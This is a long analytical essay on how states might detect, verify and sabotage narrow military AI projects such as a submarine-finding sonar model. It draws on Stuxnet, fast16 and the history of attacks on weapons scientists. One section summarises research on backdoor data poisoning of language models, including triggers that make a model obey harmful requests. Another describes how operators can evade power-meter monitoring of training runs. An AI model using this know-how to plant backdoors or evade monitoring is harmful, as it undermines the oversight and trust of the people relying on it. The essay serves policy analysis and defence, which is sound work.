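Published scientific systems give some idea of how small a narrow project can be. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips. It trained GraphCast, a weather model, in about four weeks on 32 newer TPUs. Each cluster had roughly the raw speed of eight or nine H100 chips. Running at full speed, the clusters could have performed at most about $7.5 \times 10^{21}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations, respectively, in those periods.

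A general AI project can use far more computation than a narrow one. For example, 100,000 H100s, about half the capacity of the Google site in Nebraska, would perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations if they ran at 40% of full speed for 90 days. That is at least 40,000 times as many as AlphaFold's training took and 14,000 times as many as GraphCast's.

The difference in power is even greater. Nine H100s draw about 9 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Anthropic and Amazon use, as the largest site in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. It could draw over 100,000 times as much power as the nine chips, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

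These comparisons slightly understate how much computing narrow systems need, because they leave out failed experiments. A model that combined years of sonar recordings with satellite images might also need far more computing than a weather model. But even a cluster 100 times as large as the weather model's would draw less than one megawatt.

The largest AI projects are easier to detect than narrow ones, and that gap may also be widening. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest projects are becoming more conspicuous. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of skill, which makes narrow projects easier to hide.

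### How the signs disappear

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find data centres of different sizes. The table gives its figures, using the H100 as the unit.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling | Where else such cooling is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on buildings this small |
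| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The smallest facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

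The discussion so far assumes that states don't hide their projects. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could conceal 100,000 H100s underwater. It concludes that hiding them in what looks like an ordinary industrial site would be easier, since trucks could deliver the equipment and staff could come and go without raising suspicion. A navy could hide them even more easily, because people expect its buildings to be guarded.

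Analysts can also count chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. These counts help analysts estimate the maximum size of a secret superintelligence project, but not of an AI system for finding submarines, which could run on chips that the navy bought openly for something else.

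Hiring is a little more informative. A laboratory that suddenly recruits specialists in underwater sound is probably building a specialized system rather than a chatbot. But navies have always employed such specialists, mostly to work on ordinary sonar. Procurement is ambiguous for the same reason, although a large order for seabed microphones would be hard to explain away.

Tests may be the best evidence of a dangerous narrow project. To train a model to recognize the sound of a submarine, engineers need recordings made when they knew where the submarine was, so they might send one of their own past the sensors repeatedly. A rival could notice these trials but could not easily tell how well the model performed, which is what it most needs to know.

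### Arnold's four problems

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress toward superintelligence, and describes four problems that would make them bad at this. Three of these problems are worse for narrow projects.

Chips, data centres and computing power are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Arnold therefore wants intelligence services to follow algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data as well. Computing power is at least a rough guide to progress towards superintelligence, which would probably take many chips to build. An AI model for finding submarines might depend mostly on a rare collection of recordings, which would not show up in satellite images.

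Development is also spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several with more than one site. Narrow military projects are scattered among navies, contractors and universities, so a rival has many more places to watch. But once it finds the right laboratory, it may have found the whole project.

Spying can cause a crisis, partly because a state that catches a spy can't tell whether the spy came to monitor its progress or steal its technology. The danger is greater with a model that finds submarines, because proof of the model's purpose would probably be on a classified naval network, near information about the navy's own submarines. An admiral who discovered intruders there might conclude that the rival was preparing for war.

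Arnold also worries that a laboratory could go from breakthrough to superintelligence before its rivals understood what had happened. Such speed is less troubling in a narrow project. A better sonar model might also appear overnight, but it would not go on to invent other weapons, and a rival could still try to hide its submarines from it.

Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. The owner of a system that finds submarines might prefer to exaggerate its progress, since a rival that believed its submarines were exposed might behave more cautiously in a dispute, though it might also attack.

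### The dead zone for arms control

Inspections could in principle settle some of these doubts. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) focuses on two variables to explain why states accept inspections for some technologies and refuse them for others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

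When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, a treaty needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where states reject almost every form of arms control.

They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Cyber weapons, modern drones and space technology since 1970 all fell in the dead zone, and states reached almost no agreements on them. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much about American satellites. The one real agreement in the dead zone, on biological weapons, has no system for checking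 compliance.

Nuclear technology is a useful contrast. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the two uses are hard to tell apart. States still accepted inspectors because a tour of a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. The contrast supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument, although they classified the technologies themselves and politics also affects treaties.

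Vaynman and Volpe's chapter for Kreps and colleagues puts AI in the dead zone. A company can turn an algorithm that manages deliveries into one that manages drones, and inspectors trying to tell them apart might have to see the code, the training data and how the owner used the system. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They say AI built for niche military tasks may be an exception.

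An AI system for finding submarines might be a dangerous narrow project. It would have few civilian uses, so inspecting it would reveal little about the economy. But it would be deeply embedded in the navy. To confirm that it could not find missile submarines, inspectors might need to know where the sensors were and what the navy's own submarines sounded like. No navy is likely to agree to share that information.

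A saboteur doesn't need permission to inspect anything, so its main difficulty is distinguishability. Integration still matters because it increases the damage from hitting the wrong target. Distinguishability can change over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States then stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

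### The cartel proposal

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and AI companies to create a similar difference on purpose by forming a cartel that sets standards for military AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run it on special chips, develop it on networks cut off from civilian ones, or make its decisions easier for people to follow. They would share military AI only with countries that accepted the standards.

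Companies might join because governments are large customers and could exclude firms that stayed out. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

The proposal would help with some narrow systems, such as drones that look like civilian ones. It would help less with the submarine finder, because a watermark might show that a model was military without showing whether it was built to find missile submarines or fishing boats. Vaynman and Volpe also say that such a cartel can work only if nobody can gain a large advantage by cheating. A secret model that exposed a rival's nuclear forces would give its owner a very large one.

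Threats of sabotage would give states another reason not to label their projects honestly. If a rival had promised to sabotage dangerous military AI, a navy that labelled its submarine-finding AI would be helping the rival choose a target. States probably can't have both honest labels and a policy of attacking the projects those labels reveal.

### Is a cyber tool a separate project?

There may be no narrow hacking project for a rival to identify, because the best general models are already skilled hackers, and their owners may not have set out to give them that skill.

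In October 2026 the technology news site The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for its general model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models (9.5 points out of 57.5).

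This is one test of one model, and Moonshot may have missed some of the material. Still, it suggests that most of the model's hacking skill came from general ability, such as understanding software and carrying out long tasks. A rival that wanted to prevent that skill would have to stop the general model, which millions of people might use for other things.

A military hacking unit still needs specialised resources, such as a stock of undisclosed software flaws, a map of its opponent's networks and people who know how to use both. It might also train a general model further on real attacks. That training could take very little computing, and the unit would not need to build its own general model, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. From outside, the unit would look much like a team that defends networks, which needs most of the same skills.

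A submarine finder is easier to treat as a separate project than a hacking tool is. Even a very capable general model can't learn what a particular submarine sounds like from 50 kilometres away without recordings that only a few navies have. A rival could therefore at least identify what the submarine finder's owner must collect, whereas the hacking tool might take only a few weeks' work on a model that anyone can download.

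### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test for dangerous projects would produce many false alarms if most projects were harmless. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a share $b$ of all projects is dangerous, the chance that a flagged project really is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.9b}{0.9b + 0.05(1-b)}$$

Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. In a country with 200 narrow military AI programs, two of them dangerous, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous programs and 9.9 harmless ones, so only 15% of flags would be correct. If the same test were applied to ten giant data centres, two of them training dangerous general systems, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous sites and 0.4 harmless ones, and 82% of flags would be correct.

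The numbers are invented, but a large pool of mostly ordinary programs is realistic. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military AI that recognises faces, steers drones, manages supplies and handles office work. Few of these systems could threaten anyone's survival.

The test could wrongly flag only 0.2% of the harmless programs among the 200 if 82% of its flags were to be correct. Requiring a second, independent and equally accurate test to confirm each flag would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 77%. But the state would miss more real threats, as with combining sensors to find submarines. The chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous programs would rise from 19% to 34%.

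If the state sabotaged every program that the single test flagged, it would carry out about 12 attacks to stop fewer than two dangerous programs. If each attack had a 1% chance of starting a war, the total risk of war would be about 11%, compared with about 2% for the giant data centres.

### Acting on uncertain intelligence

Sabotaging a flagged project makes sense when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds K/H, where K is the downside of sabotage, including the risk of escalation, and H is the benefit of stopping a dangerous project. At a 15% chance, H must be more than about 6.5 times K. At 82%, it must be more than about 1.2 times K. A state that thinks a submarine finder could end its existence may consider a 15% chance more than enough to justify an attack.

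The suspect can also affect what the other side sees. *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models this kind of contest as a game between a state that may be building a bomb and an enemy with imperfect intelligence. In the AI case, a navy that knew its rival was watching chip purchases could rent computing power instead. Harmless programs would have no reason to hide, so the test would flag them as often as before. If hiding reduced the test's success at catching dangerous programs from 90% to 50%, a flag would be right only 9% of the time.

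A state may become much more afraid of a rival's project over time, even if it learns nothing new about it. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can only imperfectly observe a rival's efforts and progress toward nuclear weapons. Similar uncertainty could matter for a submarine finder. If a project to build one has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and success leaves no visible sign, then after five quiet years there is a 41% chance that it has already succeeded.

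The invasion of Iraq is the best-known case of states acting on bad intelligence about weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, largely because they believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

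Some of the evidence was real but ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. Other evidence was false. Claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making them up. Saddam Hussein had also been reluctant to dispel every suspicion, partly because he wanted to deter Iran.

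All these problems could arise with narrow AI. A batch of chips is at least as ambiguous as an aluminium tube. Several reports about a secret sonar model might come from the same unreliable engineer, in which case a second test would add very little. The navy might even encourage the reports. Spies looking for nuclear weapons can also search for large industrial plants, which an AI model for finding submarines doesn't need.

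In Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive war, which they illustrate with the Iraq war, the more effective such wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not building weapons. If the same holds for sabotage, better and quieter methods could lead to more mistakes, and those mistakes might go unnoticed. The United States learned it had been wrong about Iraq by occupying it, but a state that secretly corrupted a harmless laboratory's data might believe for years that it had prevented a disaster.

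### Inspecting a small project

The MAIM proposal calls for inspections of AI facilities, and researchers have worked out in some detail how these might work. Most of the methods are for large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

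Power meters show both the promise and the limits of the technical methods. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Operators could sometimes evade it by varying the work in each cycle, but in small-scale tests this meant they needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to train an equally good model. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs.

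The meter has to be at a site that inspectors already know about. It detects the rhythm of training but doesn't show what the model is learning. In the simulations, one main job uses 90% of the power for AI work, and Kimpson and colleagues treat several smaller training runs as background noise. A training run for a submarine-finding model in a large data centre would be part of that noise.

Rules based on cluster size have a similar gap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the strictest that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would monitor only clusters of 16 H100s or more. AlphaFold's and GraphCast's clusters were both slower than that. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many universities and small companies.

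Devices that record what each chip is doing could reveal more, but the navy would have good reason not to let inspectors install them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities because inspections there could leak secrets. A submarine finder trained on classified recordings probably could not follow that rule, though a superintelligence project might be able to.

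Whistleblowers and interviews can expose a project however few chips it uses, but they are less likely to expose one with few employees. If each employee has a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 2,000 employees will almost certainly be exposed that year, while one with 20 has less than a 10% chance. The smaller team may also be more loyal, and reporting a military secret to a foreign power is a serious crime.

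Inspecting the sensors looks more promising than inspecting the model. States have often accepted inspections when a treaty strictly limited where inspectors could go, as the Korean armistice did by confining them to designated ports. Two navies could let inspectors count the cables from seabed microphones at the stations where they come ashore, without seeing any recordings. Inspectors would then notice if either navy began covering a new stretch of ocean, but not if it wrote better software for the microphones it already had.

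## Sabotaging researchers, datasets and software instead of hardware

A state that has found a rival's submarine-detection project still has to decide what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have large data centres in mind. Those are sensible targets when the rival is building superintelligence, because it could need years to rebuild one.

A narrow project would lose much less. If a navy trains its model for four weeks on a few dozen chips and an attacker destroys the chips on the last day, the navy loses four weeks of training, plus the time it takes to find other chips. If the engineers save the half-trained model somewhere else every night, they lose one day's training. The finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy onto a portable drive.

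MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop even much bigger projects. Developers can restore the last version of a model saved before the sabotage. A big project may use several kinds of chips belonging to several organisations, and staff could cut the power before malicious software reached most of the chips. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed progress but never stopped it, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

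Saboteurs would do better to attack something the navy cannot replace in a few weeks, or to do damage that it doesn't notice. If sabotage stays hidden for u months, wastes a share w of the team's work during that time and then takes r months to repair, the total delay is

$$wu + r$$

The navy notices destroyed chips immediately, so u is zero and the delay might be one month. Hidden sabotage that wastes half the team's work for two years and takes three months to repair causes a delay of 15 months. Destroying recordings that have no backup would be obvious at once, but r could be many years.

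### Rare recordings

A navy that makes eight useful recordings of a rival's submarines each year needs a decade to collect 80. It could send out more patrols, but it can't buy such recordings, and old ones become less useful whenever the rival makes its submarines quieter. Radar signatures, the patterns that identify a type of vehicle in a radar image, are probably quicker to replace, because satellites can pass over a missile base every day.

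Copies protect an archive very well against destruction. If an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each of five copies, and the copies are far enough apart for those chances to be independent, the chance of destroying all five is about 3%. The navy would certainly discover the attempt. The attack need not kill anyone, so the political consequences might be modest unless the navy interpreted the break-in as preparation for war.

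Backups are less useful against corruption that goes unnoticed, because the navy will copy the corrupted files too. If it keeps backups for one year and nobody notices the damage for two, it has no clean version left. It can avoid this by keeping the original recordings offline and never overwriting them, which costs little.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

Data poisoning means slipping misleading examples into a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

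The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that shows only when a particular trigger appears. In this case, the trigger was a phrase meant to make the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

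The number of poisoned examples again mattered most when the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model how to behave. They trained an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This is good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a language model, but much weaker evidence about a navy's sonar model. Anthropic stresses that these were simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model, or whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

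The bigger difference is access. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anybody can publish 250 documents, but the sonar recordings are on a classified network, so the attacker would need an insider or a very good hacker. The poison would also be easier to notice. It made up about one part in 600,000 of the largest model's training data, whereas 250 bad recordings in an archive of 2,000 would be one in eight, and specialists may have listened to all of them. Far fewer bad recordings might be enough to poison a small archive, but the study did not test that, since all its models learned from text.

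Testing also offers some protection. For example, a sound model might detect 90% of submarines and a crudely poisoned one 60%. The navy sends one of its own submarines past the sensors 20 times and accepts the model if it detects at least 16 passes. A sound model passes about 96% of the time and the poisoned one about 5% of the time. But if the poisoning affects only detection of the rival's newest submarine, which never appears in the trials, the navy could run thousands of trials without noticing the poisoning.

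That kind of flaw could make the rival dangerously overconfident, even though it would keep the threatened state's submarines hidden while the rival wasted its money. In the earlier illustration, an attacker loses 1 by striking and another 100 if it suffers retaliation. Suppose the prize is worth 50, and the rival's leaders think they have a 90% chance of destroying every submarine when the real chance is 10%. They expect to gain 34 from a first strike, but on average they would lose 86, and the country they attacked would also suffer terribly. Sabotage is therefore much safer when the rival can see that its model performs poorly than when the rival is misled into trusting it.

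### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known case of software sabotage against a nuclear program, was malicious software aimed at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush reportedly disliked both of his obvious options, supporting an Israeli air strike or relying on talks with Iran. He asked for a third, and American and Israeli agencies spent years developing one.

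According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the developers tested the idea in the United States in early 2006, and Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. A Dutch mole installed the software at Natanz in the autumn of 2007.

The attackers used at least two methods. The first interfered with valves. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) notes that this version targeted only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant, perhaps so that the damage would not arouse suspicion. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke. Meanwhile, the operators saw old sensor readings that looked normal. Aanonsen reports that the plant's managers blamed human error.

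*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. The Christian Science Monitor put the peak number installed at 8,692, so Iran lost about 11.5%. Nobody outside the operation recognised the sabotage until 2010, when Stuxnet had spread beyond Natanz and was making other computers crash.

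### How long did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Analysts still disagree about how much this achieved. A plant that loses 11.5% of its capacity for six months loses about three weeks of full production. The real loss was probably larger, because Iran also shut down many groups of centrifuges for months. The Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that the attack "rattled the Iranians", delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not stop the stock of enriched uranium from growing.

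That stock rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. This shows that the delay was far from crippling, though it does not prove that Stuxnet failed, since the stock might have grown faster without it. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the attack even helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, as Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports.

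The security specialist Ralph Langner disagreed. His *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) drew attention to the earlier, subtler version of Stuxnet and concluded that cyberweapons work. Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* also argues that the attackers wanted to buy time for negotiations, not to destroy the plant. By that standard, a modest delay counts as a partial success. Even after Stuxnet was discovered, Iranian engineers had to wonder whether every fault was sabotage.

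The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), argued from the Stuxnet case that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones, contrary to the popular idea that they favour the weak. He also argued that such a weapon is harder to build than people think, and that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is already preventing war.

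He defended this view against another political scientist, Lucas Kello, in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Kello had cited Stuxnet as a sign that cyberweapons were revolutionary and that defending against them was enormously expensive. Lindsay replied that Bush had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of what the United States and Israel had already spent on their intelligence agencies. Iran, by contrast, had neglected cheap precautions such as changing default passwords, and after the discovery it got expert help from the world's security researchers for free. Lindsay added that the attackers had to keep the damage small to avoid being caught.

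The states that sabotaged Natanz were far stronger than Iran, so the case is little reason to expect that a state behind in AI will sabotage the leader. The damage at Natanz was also harder to repair than damage to most AI projects would be, because Iran had to build a new centrifuge for each one it lost, whereas an AI project can restore a damaged file from a backup. Of Stuxnet's methods, deception applies best to AI, because staff who believe false readings won't look for a backup.

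The political consequences of Stuxnet seem to have been bearable, since Iran did not go to war over it. Aanonsen cites scholars who see such attacks as a way to relieve the pressure for military action. Others think Stuxnet pushed Iran to build up its own cyber forces, which soon carried out major attacks.

### fast16 and corrupted calculations

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, malware that seems to date from about 2005. Fast16 changed the results of engineering calculations rather than breaking equipment.

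A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs the malware targeted, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as car crashes, but fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, as in a nuclear weapon. The physicist David Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the target was very probably Iran, though he couldn't rule out North Korea or Syria. SentinelOne's researchers first learned of fast16 from a mention in leaked US National Security Agency tools, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it.

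Many reports describe fast16 as a forerunner of Stuxnet. The code is older than the attack on Natanz, but Stuxnet was already in development in 2005, so the two may have been parts of one campaign.

Albright thinks the false results made good designs look like failures, so engineers might have spent months correcting a problem that didn't exist. Symantec is less sure, and says the results might instead have made bad designs look good, or have been so inconsistent that an expert would have noticed something wrong. fast16 could interfere with up to ten versions of the simulation programs. Support for one of the older versions seems to have been added after support for a newer one, perhaps because frustrated engineers had gone back to it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long the sabotage lasted or how much time the engineers lost.

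This is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a narrow AI project, which consists almost entirely of calculation. A team building a submarine finder might train 50 versions of its model and keep the one that scores best. If a saboteur corrupts the scoring program, the team may throw away its best version and spend a year improving a worse one. In the earlier formula, w and u could both be large, even though r would be only the few days needed to reinstall the scoring program and rescore the old versions.

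Discovery depends heavily on whether anyone checks the results independently. fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on the next machine would get the same wrong answer. Security Affairs' *Fast16* quotes SentinelOne as saying that checking the calculation on a truly separate system would have exposed the sabotage. A navy whose model needs only a few dozen chips could easily take this precaution, but it would be far more expensive for a superintelligence project, which could hardly repeat its biggest training run just to check it.

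Malware may also be harder to hide now. The SentinelOne researchers already had the fast16 file in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until they used AI to analyse it. A navy could use AI to search its own computers for malware, although its rival could use AI to write better malware.

### Attacks on scientists

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller includes people, from AI researchers to investors, among the possible targets of preventive attack. An attacker might kill or threaten them. Mueller expects the response to depend on how outrageous the act is and how easy it is to trace. Killing a researcher is outrageous, but it can be hard to prove who ordered it.

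States have attacked weapons researchers before. On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, where German engineers were developing the V-2 rocket. The planners wanted to kill the scientists and engineers, so they made their housing one of the main targets. The raid killed Walter Thiel, who led the work on the rocket's engine but had largely finished it by then. Wernher von Braun, the technical director, survived. Many bombs fell on a camp for foreign labourers, killing hundreds of them. Historians often estimate that the raid delayed the V-2 by about two months. Germany moved production into tunnels, where thousands of prisoners died, and began firing V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944.

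In the early 1960s Israel threatened and attacked German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. A businessman who supplied the program disappeared, a letter bomb maimed an engineer's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men, one of them an Israeli agent, for threatening an engineer's daughter. The scandal embarrassed Israel, and the head of the Mossad, its intelligence service, resigned. West Germany then helped draw many of the engineers home with better jobs. Egypt never solved the rockets' guidance problems, but it later got Scud missiles from the Soviet Union.

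Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, was building an enormous gun for Iraq when someone shot him outside his Brussels flat in March 1990. Many people suspect Israel, but nobody has identified the killers. Work on the gun stopped. Bull's death was probably one reason, but British customs officers also seized parts of the barrel the next month, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. Iraq's other weapons programs continued without him.

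Attackers killed four scientists and engineers linked to Iran's nuclear work between January 2010 and January 2012, while the country's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel considered the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons program, was shot dead in November 2020. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors.

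In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during its twelve-day war with Iran. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that losing the whole group had set the program back by years. Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, said that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned. It is hard to judge who was right, because Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the same war. According to Zetter Zero Day, physical attacks had still not eliminated Iran's nuclear program by the spring of 2026.

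These cases suggest that a killing matters most when the victim is early in the work and has few colleagues who could continue it. Bull had a rare skill and an unfinished design. Thiel's death came too late, and Iran had enough specialists to replace the ones it lost. A submarine-finding project is probably most vulnerable when one analyst has noticed what gives a submarine away and hasn't yet written it down. After training, the model contains much of what the analyst knew. But a foreign spy is least likely to know that the project exists, or to be right about its purpose, at that early stage.

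### Recruiting them instead

A state can also remove researchers from a rival's project by hiring them. After the Second World War, the United States recruited more than 1,500 German specialists, including Wernher von Braun. In the 1990s, Western governments and Japan paid thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend easier immigration for AI scientists, though they present this as a way to strengthen the economy.

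If a rival is building an AI to find submarines, recruiting its researchers has an advantage over killing them, because a defector can show the new employer how to hide its own submarines, as a stolen copy of the model could. Recruitment also does much less political damage, because a job offer isn't an act of war, even if the rival government regards accepting it as treason.

Encouraging defection works only if people want to leave. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2007 that the CIA had tried for about two years to persuade Iranian nuclear specialists to defect and had succeeded with only a handful. A navy can refuse to let its specialists travel, and some apparent defectors may be spies.

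Recruiting a project's researchers is less likely to stop it when several of them share each essential skill. If three people have a skill and each has a 30% chance of accepting an offer, there is a 66% chance that at least one leaves but less than a 3% chance that all three do. The recruiting state would probably learn a great deal about the project and almost certainly fail to stop it. If only one person has the skill, the chance of removing it is 30%.

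### Is it lawful or right to kill civilian researchers?

In peacetime, sending agents to kill a researcher abroad violates the other country's sovereignty and the researcher's right to life. A claim of self-defence would probably fail, as such claims usually do for preventive attacks.

In wartime, a naval officer who works on the model is a lawful target, but a civilian colleague usually isn't. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not generally count designing weapons as direct participation. Some of the experts it consulted doubted whether this should apply to a scientist whose knowledge could decide a war. An attacker may still be allowed to bomb a military laboratory in wartime and kill civilians inside, if their deaths would not be excessive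 compared with the military gain.

The moral case for such killings is that a researcher who knowingly helps build a terrible weapon shares responsibility for it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that moral responsibility for an unjust threat matters more than whether someone wears a uniform. This argument has some force if killing one designer would prevent a nuclear attack.

The case for killing researchers is much weaker for most people on a narrow AI project. An engineer who improves a model's detection of faint sounds may think the work will protect ships, or may not know its purpose. The model might never contribute to an attack. The attacker could also be wrong about whether the project is dangerous. In the previous section's example, only 15% of the programs that a test flagged were dangerous. A state that killed five people in each flagged program would kill about 28 people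 in harmless programs for every five in dangerous ones. If it corrupted a harmless laboratory's data instead, the laboratory could at least repair the damage.

A state that kills foreign researchers gives other governments a reason to kill its researchers in return. American and Chinese AI researchers publish under their own names, attend conferences and live at ordinary addresses, so both countries would be very vulnerable to retaliation.

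### How fragile is a small team?

Narrow AI projects may be fragile because they can depend on a few specialists. A secret naval project might have 20 employees, with only two or three who understand both machine learning and underwater sound. Training a replacement could take years, and getting one a security clearance could take months more. Some of what these people know, such as which odd noises are worth a second look, may not be written down. A superintelligence project with thousands of employees would be little affected by losing three of them.

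However, much of the work is easy to recover. The methods for training a sound-recognition model are largely public, colleagues have copies of the code, and AI can now rewrite much of any code that is lost. A successor who has the recordings and the last working model can start from there, and might even find a better approach.

The owner also controls how vulnerable the project is to losing people. If only one person has an essential skill and there is a 20% chance of losing that person, training a second reduces the chance of losing the skill to 4%, and a third to under 1%, as long as an attacker can't reach them all at once. This training costs little compared with the submarines and seabed sensors a navy already pays for.

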